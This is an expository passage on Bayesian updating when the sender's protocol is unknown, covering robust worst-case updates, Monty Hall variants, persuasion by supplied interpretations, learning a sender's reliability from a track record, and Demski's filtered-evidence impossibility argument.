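A receiver who wants a single answer without a prior over protocols can choose the update that does best in the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats updating as a game. The sender knows the state and chooses a true message. The receiver then assigns each state a probability and incurs a loss, which is larger if the true state got a low probability. The receiver chooses the update that minimizes the expected loss against a sender who tries to maximize it.

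In one example, someone rolls a fair die and must say either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. Both statements are true if the result is 3 or 4. A receiver who hears the first statement and updates on it at face value gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/4 each.

Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the true number. Let x be the probability that the receiver gives to 3, and also to 4, after either message. The other two numbers get (1 − 2x)/2 each. Since two thirds of rolls land on 1, 2, 5 or 6, the expected loss is

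−(2/3) log [(1 − 2x)/2] − (1/3) log x

This is smallest at x = 1/6. After hearing {1, 2, 3, 4}, the receiver should therefore give probabilities of 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. The sender can't increase the expected loss, because the loss on a 3 or a 4 is the same after either message. With logarithms to base 2, the worst-case update has an expected loss of 1.92 under every protocol the sender could follow, compared with 2 for the face-value update.

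The update is also exactly right if the sender picks at random when both messages are true, because a 3 then has the same posterior probability after either message. Van Ommen and colleagues show that logarithmic loss always leads to a protocol with this property, at least for the messages the sender uses. They call the property *reverse* coarsening at random because it requires a state to be equally probable after every message that leaves it possible. If a Monty Hall host must reveal a goat and his protocol has this property, the contestant's door has a 1/3 probability of hiding the car whichever door the host opens.

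The answer can depend on how the receiver measures loss. Van Ommen and colleagues give an example in which one of the Monty Hall doors is split in two. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. The car is behind door 1 or door 2 with probability 1/3 each, and behind door 3 or door 4 with probability 1/6 each. The host opens either door 2 or doors 3 and 4 together. Squared loss, or the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the doors. The table gives the worst-case probability that the car is behind door 1.

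| Loss | Host opens doors 3 and 4 | Host opens door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Squared | 0.378 | 0.282 |

The difference arises because squared loss also depends on how the contestant divides the remaining probability among the other doors. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that the choice of loss does not affect the worst-case protocol if every message leaves two states possible or if every message rules out exactly one state. This holds for losses that treat all states alike and meet some technical conditions. The logarithmic answer also suits a receiver who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings, whatever the payoffs.

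Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that few senders try to be as uninformative as they can. They defend the method because it guarantees a limit on expected loss, which any other update could exceed under some protocol. They also point out that the method amounts to recommending a particular prior over protocols, so it doesn't conflict with averaging over them.

But the guarantee can be too weak to settle a decision. A host who may decline to open a door maximizes the contestant's logarithmic loss by never opening one, in which case the contestant gives each door a probability of 1/3. If he opens door 3 anyway, the contestant can give door 1 any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 without increasing the worst-case loss. The table compares the three responses.

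| Response | Staying wins, if the host must reveal a goat | Staying wins, if the host may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Average over protocols | 1/3 if the contestant expects no preference between doors | 1/2 if the standard host and one who offers only after a correct pick are equally likely |
| Report a range | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Prepare for the worst case, with logarithmic loss | 1/3 | Anything from 1/3 to 2/3 |

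An even simpler option is to ignore the message. *Updating Probabilities* reports that in many situations this works better than a face-value update. Art would then keep his probability of 1/3, which is correct if the guard tosses a fair coin.

### Senders who supply the interpretation

Some senders tell the receiver how to interpret the evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who can't change or hide the data but can propose an explanation of it. In its main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If one rate applies to all five startups, the next one will succeed with probability 4/7, or 57%. A persuader who wants the investor to invest says that things changed after the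 second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises the probability to 4/5, or 80%.

The record of two failures and then three successes has probability 1/60 if the entrepreneur's success rate stayed the same, and 1/12 if it changed after the second startup. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers adopt whichever explanation makes the data more probable. The investor therefore accepts the persuader's explanation that the rate changed, even if it never did.

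This investor has no prior over explanations and doesn't consider that the persuader chose the explanation after seeing the record. Suppose a more careful investor starts with a 20% probability that the rate changed once, and thinks the change is equally likely at each of the four points between startups. The record then raises this investor's probability for the persuader's explanation only from 5% to 20%, and the investor gives the next startup a 64% chance of success.

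Even a careless receiver limits what a persuader can achieve. By Bayes' rule, a state's posterior can't exceed its prior divided by the probability the explanation assigns to the data. An explanation that makes the data unsurprising therefore can't change beliefs much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam observe that nobody could convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James. Suppose the fan's prior is one in a million and the fan expects 70% of free throws to succeed. An explanation that fits at least as well can't raise the probability above one in 700,000.

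The limit is much looser for the investor, whose own explanation gives the record a probability of only 1/60. A persuader could make a range of success rates up to 60 times as probable as before. Longer records have lower probabilities under any explanation that allows for chance, so more data can make a receiver easier to mislead. But when persuaders compete, each tries to offer an explanation that fits the data better than the others do. This favours explanations that make the data unsurprising, so receivers learn little from it.

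Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver's payoff into the gain from replacing the receiver's own explanation with the true one and the change from then replacing the true one with the persuader's. If the receiver's own explanation was already true, the first part is zero, and adopting a false explanation can only lower the payoff.

A receiver can also test whether an interpretation fits how often each kind of news occurs. In *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023), the receiver accepts an interpretation only if it passes this test. For example, a commentator might treat rising share prices as a sign of strength and falling prices as a chance to buy. Each reading may sound plausible alone, but a receiver who accepts both becomes more optimistic whatever happens, so the posteriors can't average to the prior. Ispano nevertheless finds that the persuader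 and the receiver can both benefit when the persuader can supply interpretations that depend on the news and don't fit together.

In a 2021 article, Kfir Eliaz, Ran Spiegler and Heidi Thysen examined selective interpretation, in which the receiver gets data on the meaning of only some parts of a message. Suppose an employer has two letters about a job candidate. The first referee's phrase is three times as probable for a good candidate as for a poor one, and the second referee's faint praise is only a third as probable. An employer who starts at even odds and understands both letters should stay at even odds. If the candidate explains only how the first referee writes, an employer who ignores the second letter will put the probability of a good candidate at 75%. The employer should instead ask why the candidate explained only one letter, as a receiver should whenever a sender leaves out something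 they could have said.

Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, consider a receiver who thinks about the persuader's motives. In their example, a politician's ally knows which economic results reflect the politician's ability and which are noise. The ally wants voters to think highly of the politician, and voters know this. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the ally can only convey that the true interpretation is one of a group of interpretations. The ally can mislead these voters less than naive ones, but also conveys less to them. Voters may sometimes prefer to be naive, because their suspicion prevents the ally from passing on information that would help both sides.

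Evidence from real receivers partly supports this. Bauch and Foerster cite a 2023 experiment by Kai Barron and Tilman Fries in which fit with the data was a key factor in how persuasive an explanation was. People also tailored their explanations to their own advantage.

### Learning a protocol from a track record

A receiver who hears from the same sender repeatedly can try to learn the protocol, but has to find out the state on each occasion as well as the message. Suppose a contestant has watched past games in which the first pick was door 1 and the host always revealed a goat. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. Only the games in which the car was behind door 1 provide evidence about q, since the host had no choice in the others. If he opened door 3 in 8 of 10 such games, and the contestant began by thinking every value of q equally likely,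 the contestant's average estimate of q is now 9/12. If the contestant then picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, staying wins with probability 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

This works if the host has a fixed habit, but a sender with its own interests may behave well to build a good record. In a 1985 article by Joel Sobel, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth while little is at stake and then deceive the receiver when a lie is worth more. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Sobel's article among work on how costless messages become credible.

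For example, suppose 80% of advisers are friends who always tell the truth, and the rest are enemies. The table shows the probability that an adviser is a friend after ten true reports on minor matters.

| What enemies do on minor matters | Probability of a friend after ten true reports |
|---|---|
| Always lie | 100% |
| Tell the truth half the time | 99.98% |
| Always tell the truth | 80% |

If enemies always lied on minor matters, a single true report would prove that the adviser was a friend. An enemy would then gain by telling the truth once and lying later. The receiver should therefore consider whether an enemy would have had a reason to lie in the earlier reports. Ten true reports are good evidence that the adviser is a friend if an enemy would have gained by lying each time, but weak evidence if an enemy would have waited to lie about something more important.

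### When the full model is out of reach

All these methods require the receiver to describe the possible protocols, which may be impractical. In *Updating Probabilities*, a computer receives reports about which of 100 people have a disease, such as "at least 7 people have it". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, too many to list. Judy Benjamin has only four areas to consider, but before calling headquarters she could hardly have written down everything the duty officer might say.

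Abram Demski argues for a more basic limit in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, one of the essays that LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* collects. The argument imagines a speaker who lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, one after another without end:

1. The reasoner believes that the speaker is honest. Its probability for any sentence must therefore be at least as high as its probability that the speaker will ever assert that sentence.
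2. The reasoner can learn any pattern of statements that a computer program could produce. After enough theorems, it gives a probability above 50% to the hypothesis that the speaker will list all the theorems and nothing else.
3. The reasoner must then already give a probability above 50% to every theorem, including those the speaker hasn't reached, and below 50% to every sentence that the axioms refute.
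4. If a program could calculate these probabilities, it could sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

So if a computer can calculate a reasoner's probabilities, that reasoner can't meet all of these requirements. The argument requires infinitely many mathematical statements, so it doesn't apply to the three prisoners problem, whose full model has only four pairs.

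A commenter on the essay asked why the reasoner couldn't be mistaken about theorems the speaker hadn't yet stated. Demski replied that this would contradict the assumption of honesty. A reasoner that expects the speaker to assert a sentence eventually, and believes everything the speaker asserts, can't also think the sentence is probably false.

Another commenter accepted the proof but thought the difficulty came from requiring the reasoner to work out at once everything an endless process will produce, a problem that would arise with a dishonest speaker too. On this view, a receiver can't update perfectly on the fact that someone said something, because knowing *why* they said it could require knowing everything they will ever say. Demski agreed, and conceded that the result is better understood as a limit on how rich a class of patterns such a reasoner can learn than as a finding about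 filtered evidence. But Demski maintained that it is still a problem for the standard Bayesian account, in which a reasoner who believes a hypothesis must already believe all its consequences, however long they would take to work out.
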